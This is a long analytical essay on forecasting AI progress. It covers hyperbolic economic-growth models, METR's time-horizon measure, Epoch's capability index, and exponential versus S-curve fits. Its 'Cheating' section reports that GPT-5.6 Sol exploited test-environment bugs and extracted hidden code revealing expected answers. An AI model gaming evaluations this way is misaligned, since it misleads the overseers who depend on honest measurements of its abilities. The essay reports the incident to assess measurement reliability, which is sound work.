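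Roodman lowered and raised the values, by a factor of 2.7 for the earliest figures and by less for later ones, and the date moved by only three or four years. This suggests that a smooth bias across the whole series would have little effect on the date. The test doesn't show whether growth accelerated between the two revolutions, where the hyperbola and Hanson's modes differ most.

McEvedy and Jones's own estimates allow a rough check. The last row below uses the UN figure for 1960.

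| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000–3000 BCE | 5 to 14 | 0.05% |
| 3000–1000 BCE | 14 to 50 | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1960 | 900 to 3,020 | 0.76% |

The typical population in 1000–1500 was about 40 times that of 5000–3000 BCE. Under a simple hyperbola, the growth rate should have been 40 times as high, and with Roodman's B of 0.55, about eight times as high. It was less than twice as high, and lower than in the thousand years before 1 CE. Most of the acceleration occurred at the two ends of the series. The acceleration at the early end depends on an estimate that population rose by only a million in 5,000 years, which is among the least certain figures in the table.

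This pattern fits a few separate jumps better than continuous acceleration, but the data are too poor to settle it. Plausible errors in the figure for 1 CE alone could reverse the order of the growth rates before and after it. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that a forecaster should ask whether B is above zero, not whether it equals 1, because any positive B leads to infinity eventually. He is right about the mathematics, but a single large jump can also produce a positive estimate of B, so the estimate doesn't show that growth will accelerate again.

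### From economic history to transformative AI

One use of this history is to treat a date such as 2047 as an outside view, meaning a forecast based on the long-run record instead of the details of current technology. This argument is weak because the hyperbola has fit poorly since 1960. Forecasters also use the history to ask why acceleration stopped and whether AI could restart it, which doesn't require the hyperbola to fit precisely.

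Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, takes the second approach. He defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, so that it doubles in less than 2.7 years. For most of the past 10,000 years, a larger economy could accumulate more labour, capital and technology, the three main inputs. When birth rates fell, greater output no longer led to more workers. If AI systems could do the work of people, an economy could again turn output into labour by building more computers.

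A simplified version of Roodman's model shows what this requires. Let output be Y = A × X^(1−f), where A is technology, X stands for the inputs that investment can increase, and f is the share of production that depends on inputs it can't. Suppose that each unit of output invested in research improves technology by an amount proportional to A^φ. If φ is negative, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When X grows in step with output, growth accelerates if

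φ > 1 − 1/f.

Roodman's illustrative economy gives natural resources a share of 10%. If everything else can grow with output, growth accelerates as long as φ is above −9. He estimates φ at about −3 from US data for 1930–2015, which means that doubling technology cuts the progress from each unit of research investment to an eighth. Growth would still accelerate at that value, so the finding that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion.

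The result changes if population no longer responds to output. Labour's share in the same example is 30%, so f rises to 40% and the threshold to −1.5. Growth then stops accelerating because φ, at −3, is below the threshold. AI that replaced all of this labour would restore acceleration, but replacing only half would lower f to 25% and put the economy exactly on the threshold. These shares are illustrative, but they show why partial automation could have a much smaller effect on growth than full automation.

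The condition also concerns only whether growth accelerates, not how soon it would reach 30%. That depends partly on how fast the AI workforce can expand. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for another decade, ten billion AI instances could run for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Those instances might still be unable to replace human workers, because adding copies of a system doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

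Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, gives three reasons to expect rapid growth if AI can substitute for human labour across most of the economy: AI labour would restore the old feedback, the AI workforce could expand quickly, and automating many tasks within a short period would itself raise output. The review considers nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, and concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Davidson's full report, published by Open Philanthropy, similarly calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

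Bottlenecks are the most serious objection because they undermine the assumption that f stays constant. If AI makes cognitive work very cheap while land, energy, physical labour and official permits remain scarce, the scarce inputs' share of the economy's income, f, will rise as automation proceeds. Growth can then slow again, even after an initial surge. Supporters answer that high prices for scarce inputs strongly encourage people to automate or replace them. In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues accept both points. They expect tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate those tasks. They also describe sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption.

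Another difficulty is that modern growth has been steady. US output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If more people meant faster progress in any simple way, growth per person should have slowed too. Roodman responds that economists have no good explanation for this steadiness, and that standard models produce steady growth only because they assume it. But if the theory that population drives progress doesn't explain the last two centuries, there is less reason to trust what it implies about adding AI workers.

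In *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth driven by feedback among ideas, output and people. Current data on that feedback would help a forecaster more than another curve fitted to ancient populations. If AI is restoring the feedback, the share of income going to work that only people can do should fall, and extra spending on AI should raise output without a matching increase in human workers.

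## Measuring AI progress over time

AI capability has no obvious unit, unlike population or output, so anyone who charts it first has to turn test results into a number. The best-known chart of this kind uses METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take humans.

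A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model completes, not how long the model works alone. The model is usually several times faster than a person on those tasks.

### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. Time Horizon 1.1, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these times come from professionals with about five years' experience on average, working as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The testers know no more about a task than a new hire would, and someone familiar with the project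 would often finish sooner.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so the curve of predicted success against task length is shallow, with β about 0.6. Doubling a task's length from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%, and an error of five percentage points near the 50% mark would move the horizon by about 40%.

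The curve also does not show the large differences between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR gets a 95% interval by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The interval therefore accounts for chance in which tasks the suite contains, but not for errors in the human completion times.

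The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the models that set a record. In the January 2026 data, 11 of the 14 models set a record. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which was about seven months for 2019–2025.

### Horizons from GPT-4 to mid-2026

The values above the correction in this table come from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) released in January. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), who found it on METR's site.

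| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
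| *Correction of March 2026* | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours | No reliable estimate |

The correction fixed a mistake in METR's curve-fitting software, which had penalized steep curves and so made every model's curve too shallow. This inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and fixing it lowered recent values by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The two parts of the table are therefore not quite comparable. In the table, Opus 4.6 has 2.2 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, but the ratio would be 2.8 if the correction lowered Opus 4.5's value by 20%.

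Changing the tasks had a larger effect. When METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although both estimates used largely the same models. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 7.5 in the projected horizon. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

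### Combining benchmarks into one index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and most report the percentage a model gets right. The research group Epoch AI combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks, just as two chess players who never met can be ranked through shared opponents.

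The team fitted this equation by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. The scores don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, because shifting or stretching every C and D together (and adjusting α) leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The team therefore set WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published ECI uses the same approach on a scale with larger numbers.

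The equation also explains why benchmark charts flatten. A score climbs from 10% to 90% while capability rises by 4.4/α units. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, so a benchmark with a slope (α) of 5 would go from 10% to 90% in about 19 months. After that, even a large gain in capability can add at most 10 points. Scores are also flat near the bottom, where GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Some benchmarks level off below 100% because they contain errors, and a multiple-choice test with four options starts at about 25% because models can guess.

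The index depends on new benchmarks replacing those whose scores have flattened, and its estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero on a benchmark, its difficulty is hard to estimate from the data. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

A single number also hides differences between fields. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. The ranking of the newest models on the chart therefore depends on the mix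 of benchmarks.

### One history on four scales

The table below shows five models on different scales. The capability values are Ho and colleagues' estimates, and the WinoGrande scores are what their equation predicts from those values. The harder benchmark is invented, with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 5.

| Model | WinoGrande (predicted) | Harder benchmark (invented) | Capability | Time horizon (minutes) |
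|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83% | 5% | 1.60 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 10% | 1.77 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 52% | 2.22 | 60 |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 2.51 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 90% | 2.65 | 214 |

Capability rose in a roughly straight line from GPT-4o onwards, after a slower start, but the benchmark scores give different impressions. On WinoGrande, progress looks almost flat, with scores rising 10 points in 29 months. On the harder benchmark, scores rose from near zero to near the top, so a reader might conclude that progress took off in 2024 and was ending by late 2025.

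The time horizon looks explosive on a linear axis, because 44% of the whole rise falls in the last four months. On a logarithmic axis, it looks much like the capability column. Ho and colleagues found that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, with

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

By this formula, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year means the time horizon doubles about every four months. The two charts therefore show largely the same finding in different units. Both also draw on coding and mathematical skills, so their agreement doesn't confirm that AI is improving at the same pace in other kinds of work.

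### Whether capability has a natural scale

The straight line on the capability scale doesn't prove that capability grows linearly. Suppose we define a new score, S = e^C, and a matching difficulty, T = e^D. Ho and colleagues' equation becomes

score = S^α/(S^α + T^α),

which predicts exactly the same result for every model on every benchmark. But when C grows linearly, S grows exponentially. No benchmark score can favour one version over the other, so "capability is growing exponentially" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

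The ECI's fitting doesn't use dates or assume any growth curve, so the straight line is an empirical result. Naam writes that the ECI is designed to reflect exponential growth in capabilities, but calling the line exponential growth means adopting a scale like S.

This objection applies less to a sudden trend break. A sharp kink in capability will appear on every smooth scale, whereas gentle upward curvature can disappear with a change of scale. A claim that progress sped up abruptly in a given month is therefore easier to test than a claim that it has been accelerating all along.

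Supporters of the time horizon reply that human task time has a practical meaning. In a discussion of the measure's limits, a METR researcher who helped create the measure describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. An hour of skilled work has a price and means the same thing for GPT-4 and GPT-5. An employer can therefore learn something from a rise from one hour to two that they couldn't learn from a rise from 2.2 to 2.4 on a capability index.

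This is a good reason to report time horizons, but a weaker one to extrapolate them. The same METR author points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can automate. The remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Fithian also found that equal ratios of human time don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty for AI.

The time-horizon scale can create acceleration by itself. A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system is possible, the series must eventually grow faster than exponentially, even if the first system with an infinite horizon is only slightly better than the one before it.

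Task length is also less informative when the tasks are unlike ordinary work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He lists differences that METR acknowledges: the tasks are scored automatically, they involve no other people or agents, and few of them penalize mistakes or limit resources. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. These objections mainly affect the level of the line, but they would also affect its slope if AI improved more slowly at messy work than at tidy tasks.

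Money is another possible axis, but when OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human experts achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tried the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives horizons of $0 to $3,300 for six models. The metric includes the costs of computing and failed ideas, which task time leaves out, but the estimate of human spending is very uncertain and the results cover only one contest.

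### What moves the right edge

The newest points on the time-horizon chart are the least certain because the models solve nearly every task in the test suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that five take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task takes over 30 hours, so the data barely limit how high a strong model's horizon could be.

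A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the 34 public tasks, it fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from four machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0–50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at such optimization problems in general, so the higher figure isn't necessarily wrong. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the horizon by only 5–10%.

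The shape of the curve also matters more near the edge. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and moves the 50% crossing toward longer tasks. If every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes had succeeded, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. METR also tried giving all models the same slope. This predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative it tested, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours.

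#### Estimated human times

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks when it released the new suite. It relied on estimates for the rest, and its own comparison suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are also likely to be too high, because tasks with overestimated lengths are more likely to end up among the longest. One rough correction for this noise would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%.

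METR estimates how long tasks take using only successful human attempts, on the grounds that people often fail for unrelated reasons. But someone who gives up after six hours provides evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failures raises horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

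The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. If every human time were off by the same proportion, the trend line would shift but keep its slope, while an error that grew with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR's strongest testers did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short and the trend would look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

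#### Cheating

In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

When a model cheats on a task, an evaluator can score the attempt as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. Scoring it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success gives credit for a task it didn't solve. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours if these attempts are scored as failures, 71 hours if they are left out and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a wider gap than the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and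 Mythos Preview's minimum of 16 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's capability. If a chart shows only one of them, the trend may appear to stall or to rise sharply depending on which one is plotted.

#### The success rate

On METR's suite, 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates, but the pattern can differ on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

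Treating each range as a single length in its middle, we can draw METR's curve through the two points for each month:

| Month | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. The 80% figures are particularly rough, since they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But Naam used more of OpenAI's data, adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and also got an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam's figure for Google is about nine minutes. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it needs the 80% horizon or a stricter one. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon because that would require around 300 varied tasks at each length and almost no faulty ones.

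#### Which models and which skills

The choice of models can also change the apparent trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the ECI and included unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

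dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with public models only, with single model families and without trend lines. In dprkay's view, the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump raises the level once, whereas a faster rate keeps adding to it, so the two readings soon diverge. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

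Developers also train models for some skills much more than others. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original suite were of the lengths that mattered most for the leading models. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning tasks, which OpenAI has openly targeted in training. Solving one or two more of them could raise a model's horizon considerably. A model can improve at these tasks without improving as much elsewhere, though the post doesn't accuse developers of training for the chart.

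Automatic scoring makes this problem hard to avoid. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, so any task that a computer can score can also be used for training. Epoch AI cautions that the recent speed-up in its measures may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to check. Performance levels already differ between fields. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

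METR has begun to test skills that are harder to check. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, one of which involved judging conceptual arguments. In the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, Newsroom America reports, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, even though some capabilities in the update continued to grow exponentially.

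## Telling exponential growth from an S-curve by fitting

METR's time horizons have risen along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis since 2019. Exponential growth produces such a line, but so does an S-curve that is still far below its ceiling. Several people have fitted both curves to the data and compared the errors. The usefulness of this comparison depends on how far apart the two curves are by now and how accurately METR can measure the newest models.

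### How far an S-curve falls behind

Long before its inflection point t₀, the logistic curve y = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) is almost identical to the exponential E = Ke^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing one by the other gives

y/E = 1/(1 + e^(r(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/K.

The S-curve therefore falls short of its early exponential by a fraction of exactly y/K, which is the share of the ceiling it has already reached. This holds for any ceiling and growth rate. The last column of the table assumes an early doubling time of four months.

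| Share of ceiling reached | Shortfall from early exponential | Exponential divided by S-curve | Months since 10% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.01 | −14 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.11 | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.33 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 13 |
| 75% | 75% | 4 | 19 |
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 25 |

On METR's newer tasks, the 95% intervals for most 2025 models run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, and the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than five times its estimate. An 11% gap between an exponential and an S-curve is too small to detect with errors this large. If the error is a factor of two, we can't detect the bend from a single measurement until the S-curve reaches about half its ceiling, when it has only one doubling left.

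Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the early exponential. In practice, forecasters fit an exponential to all the data so far, and the fitted line becomes less steep as growth slows. If evenly spaced readings cover about the last ten doublings before the inflection point, the best-fitting straight line on a logarithmic axis is only 44% above the S-curve at that point, while the early exponential is 100% above it. The gap between the fitted line and the S-curve doesn't reach a factor of two until the S-curve is at 73% of its ceiling, with less than half a doubling left.

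Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in models' time horizons are highly correlated, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon. They are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's value. But the correlation also means that averaging several readings does less to reveal a bend early than it would if the errors were independent. Confidence in the overall slope helps less in detecting a bend among the newest models, because their horizons all depend on the same few long tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI, all the newest models will look too strong.

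### Estimating the ceiling

A forecaster could instead look for a falling growth rate. The logistic growth rate is r(1 − y/K), so if growth has slowed by 10%, the series is at 10% of its ceiling and can still rise tenfold. But small errors in the growth rate greatly change the estimated ceiling. If the doubling time was originally 4 months and is now 4.2, the ceiling is 21 times the current value. If it is now 5 months, the ceiling is only 5 times the current value, and if it is still 4, there is no sign of a ceiling. Kwa and colleagues used six years of data to estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. An estimate for the most recent year alone would be less certain.

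The post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* attributes the difficulty to damping. In logistic growth, a quantity y with initial growth rate r and ceiling K grows by ry − ry²/K per unit of time, and the ceiling appears only in the second term, the damping. When y is 1% of K, damping removes 1% of the growth, which is easily lost in the noise. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) similarly concludes that S-curves often fit past data very well but forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point.

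In 1994, Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure the uncertainty in such fits. Their rule of thumb, in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence as 95%. Time-horizon data are far less accurate than the rule requires. The rule also assumes that the true curve is logistic, and it applies only once the series is within one doubling of its ceiling.

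Modis also warns that fitted S-curves tend to level off too early and too low, especially when the data are noisy. To compensate, he fits the same data several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Revisions to the data are another problem. When he updated a curve of US AIDS victims after ten years, some old figures had changed by up to 80%.

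In his view, a forecaster needs a good reason to expect an S-curve, such as something that multiplies while competing for a limited resource. It is unclear what that resource would be for time horizons. Computing power, data or money could run out, but the chart doesn't show how much of each remains.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In its original paper, METR found that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly, while an exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation. Kwa and colleagues decided against curves with more parameters because they had only 12 record-setting models. They also argued that the start of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that predicting a plateau is "essentially impossible" without signs of levelling off.

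In a February 2026 preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the data already showed signs of an S-curve. They fitted an S-curve to data from 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. If that is right, growth measured in hours per year had already peaked.

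The paper gives no number for the ceiling, but a logistic ceiling is always twice the value at the inflection point. A rough refit to METR's original horizons for these models, with the inflection point fixed at 6 June 2025, gives a ceiling of about 3.5 hours. The refit's squared error is close to the paper's, so the two curves should be similar.

The three also fitted a model that separates base ability from reasoning. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, have been trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. In simplified notation, the model is

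h = c₁B(1 + c₂R),

where h is the time horizon, B is base ability, R is reasoning ability (zero for models without it), and c₁ and c₂ are fitted constants. They tried S-curves, exponentials and flexible splines for B and R. The table gives the mean squared error of each curve. The paper doesn't state the unit, but the sizes make sense only in minutes, so the last column converts them to a typical error.

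| Curve | What the fit optimized | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in the time horizon | 27.37 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, S-curves | Probability of the task results | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm | 339.93 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, splines | Probability of the task results | 511.80 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,874.67 | 54 |

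The single S-curve has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve that was fitted to minimize this error. That difference in fitting can have a large effect. The product of exponentials in the last row becomes a single exponential when c₂ is zero, so it could have matched METR's curve exactly. Its error is more than eight times as large as that curve's because it was fitted to optimize something else. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

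They describe their goal as "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML keeps that sentence but changes the title from a question to a denial, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Showing that an S-curve also fits would be enough to support the stated goal, but not the claim in the new title.

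### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The choice of error measure largely determines which curve fits best. Suppose a curve is 20% too high for both GPT-2, with a time horizon of 2 seconds, and GPT-5, which had about 138 minutes on METR's original tasks. The errors are 0.4 seconds and 28 minutes, so the squared error for GPT-5 is about 17 million times as large. If a curve missed all 15 models by the same percentage, the four newest would contribute about nine-tenths of the total squared error. If the errors were measured on the logarithms of the time horizons instead, all 15 would count equally.

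The early models can therefore have almost no effect on a fit in minutes. The refitted S-curve puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 20 seconds, although METR measured several minutes. It puts GPT-2's at roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. These misses add almost nothing to the squared error in minutes, but on a logarithmic scale they would rule the curve out. A logistic curve fitted to the logarithms must match the steady growth of the early years, which moves its inflection point much later.

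Least squares suits the logarithms of these data better than the raw minutes, because it works best when all the points have errors of similar size. METR's intervals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are both about a factor of two either way, so they are about equally wide on a log scale, but in minutes the GPT-5 interval is dozens of times wider.

A forecaster may still have reason to give the newest models more weight, since GPT-2's results may be weak evidence of what limits AI in 2025. The forecaster can do that openly by dropping the early models and fitting the logarithms of the remaining time horizons. The figures METR first published show a slowdown in 2025. The time horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every three months. From o3 to GPT-5 in August, the doubling time was about 11 months.

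The apparent bend depends heavily on one model, o3. If o3's true time horizon was 77 minutes, the three points lie exactly on an exponential with a doubling time of four and a half months, and 77 minutes is well within METR's interval for o3.

### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data set, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The refitted S-curve gives about 2.8 hours for that month and cannot exceed 3.5 hours. However, METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so this result alone could not refute the curve.

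Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a time horizon of 12 hours, but on METR's newer set of tasks. Switching to these tasks had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by about 11%, so the equivalent ceiling on the new tasks is somewhere between 3.9 and 5.4 hours. Opus 4.6's time horizon is at least twice that. Its interval of 5 to 66 hours just overlaps the range for the ceiling, but METR's lower estimates for the model are also above the range, at 7 hours without the public tasks and 8 hours with a shared slope. So are Claude Mythos Preview's minimum of 16 hours and the 11.3 hours that GPT-5.6 Sol gets if all its cheating counts as failure.

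A single error is unlikely to explain all of this. If the whole suite were too easy, the older models' horizons would also be too high, and so would the ceiling fitted to them. To explain the results, an error would have to affect only the longest tasks and be larger than a factor of two. The later models' horizons therefore refute the single S-curve as a forecast, along with the June 2025 inflection point.

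METR's long-run exponential was too slow to match the later measurements. With a doubling time of seven months, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 3.6 hours to about 6.5 hours by February 2026, roughly half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. The failure of one S-curve doesn't rule out another with a higher ceiling. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, Opus 4.6 would be at just over 1% of it, and the chart would show no bend.

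*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) ranks the Wharton team's curve first in a "hall of fame" of S-curves called too early. Second are energy forecasters who predicted year after year that solar power's growth would level off, and third is the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that birth rates would stop falling. These examples show how easily forecasters mistake an ordinary point on a trend for its turning point, but not how often they do so, because the post doesn't include cases where someone predicted a slowdown correctly.

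For trends whose causes nobody understands, the post suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. Under the post's assumptions, a trend that is T years old has an s/(T + s) chance of changing within the next s years. AI's scaling era began in about 2019, so the formula gives a 22% chance of a change within two years.

That figure depends on when the trend began. If the current trend dates from the speed-up in 2024, it is only two years old and the chance rises to 50%. Both figures are the chance of any change in the trend's shape, including further acceleration, so neither is the probability that AI progress will level off.

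### Base ability, reasoning and new breakthroughs

The model that separates base ability from reasoning has held up better than the single S-curve. If both parts follow S-curves, base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Opus 4.6 was above both forecasts, but the plateau was predicted for later. By then, METR could no longer measure the best models reliably, so the time-horizon chart cannot cleanly test that prediction.

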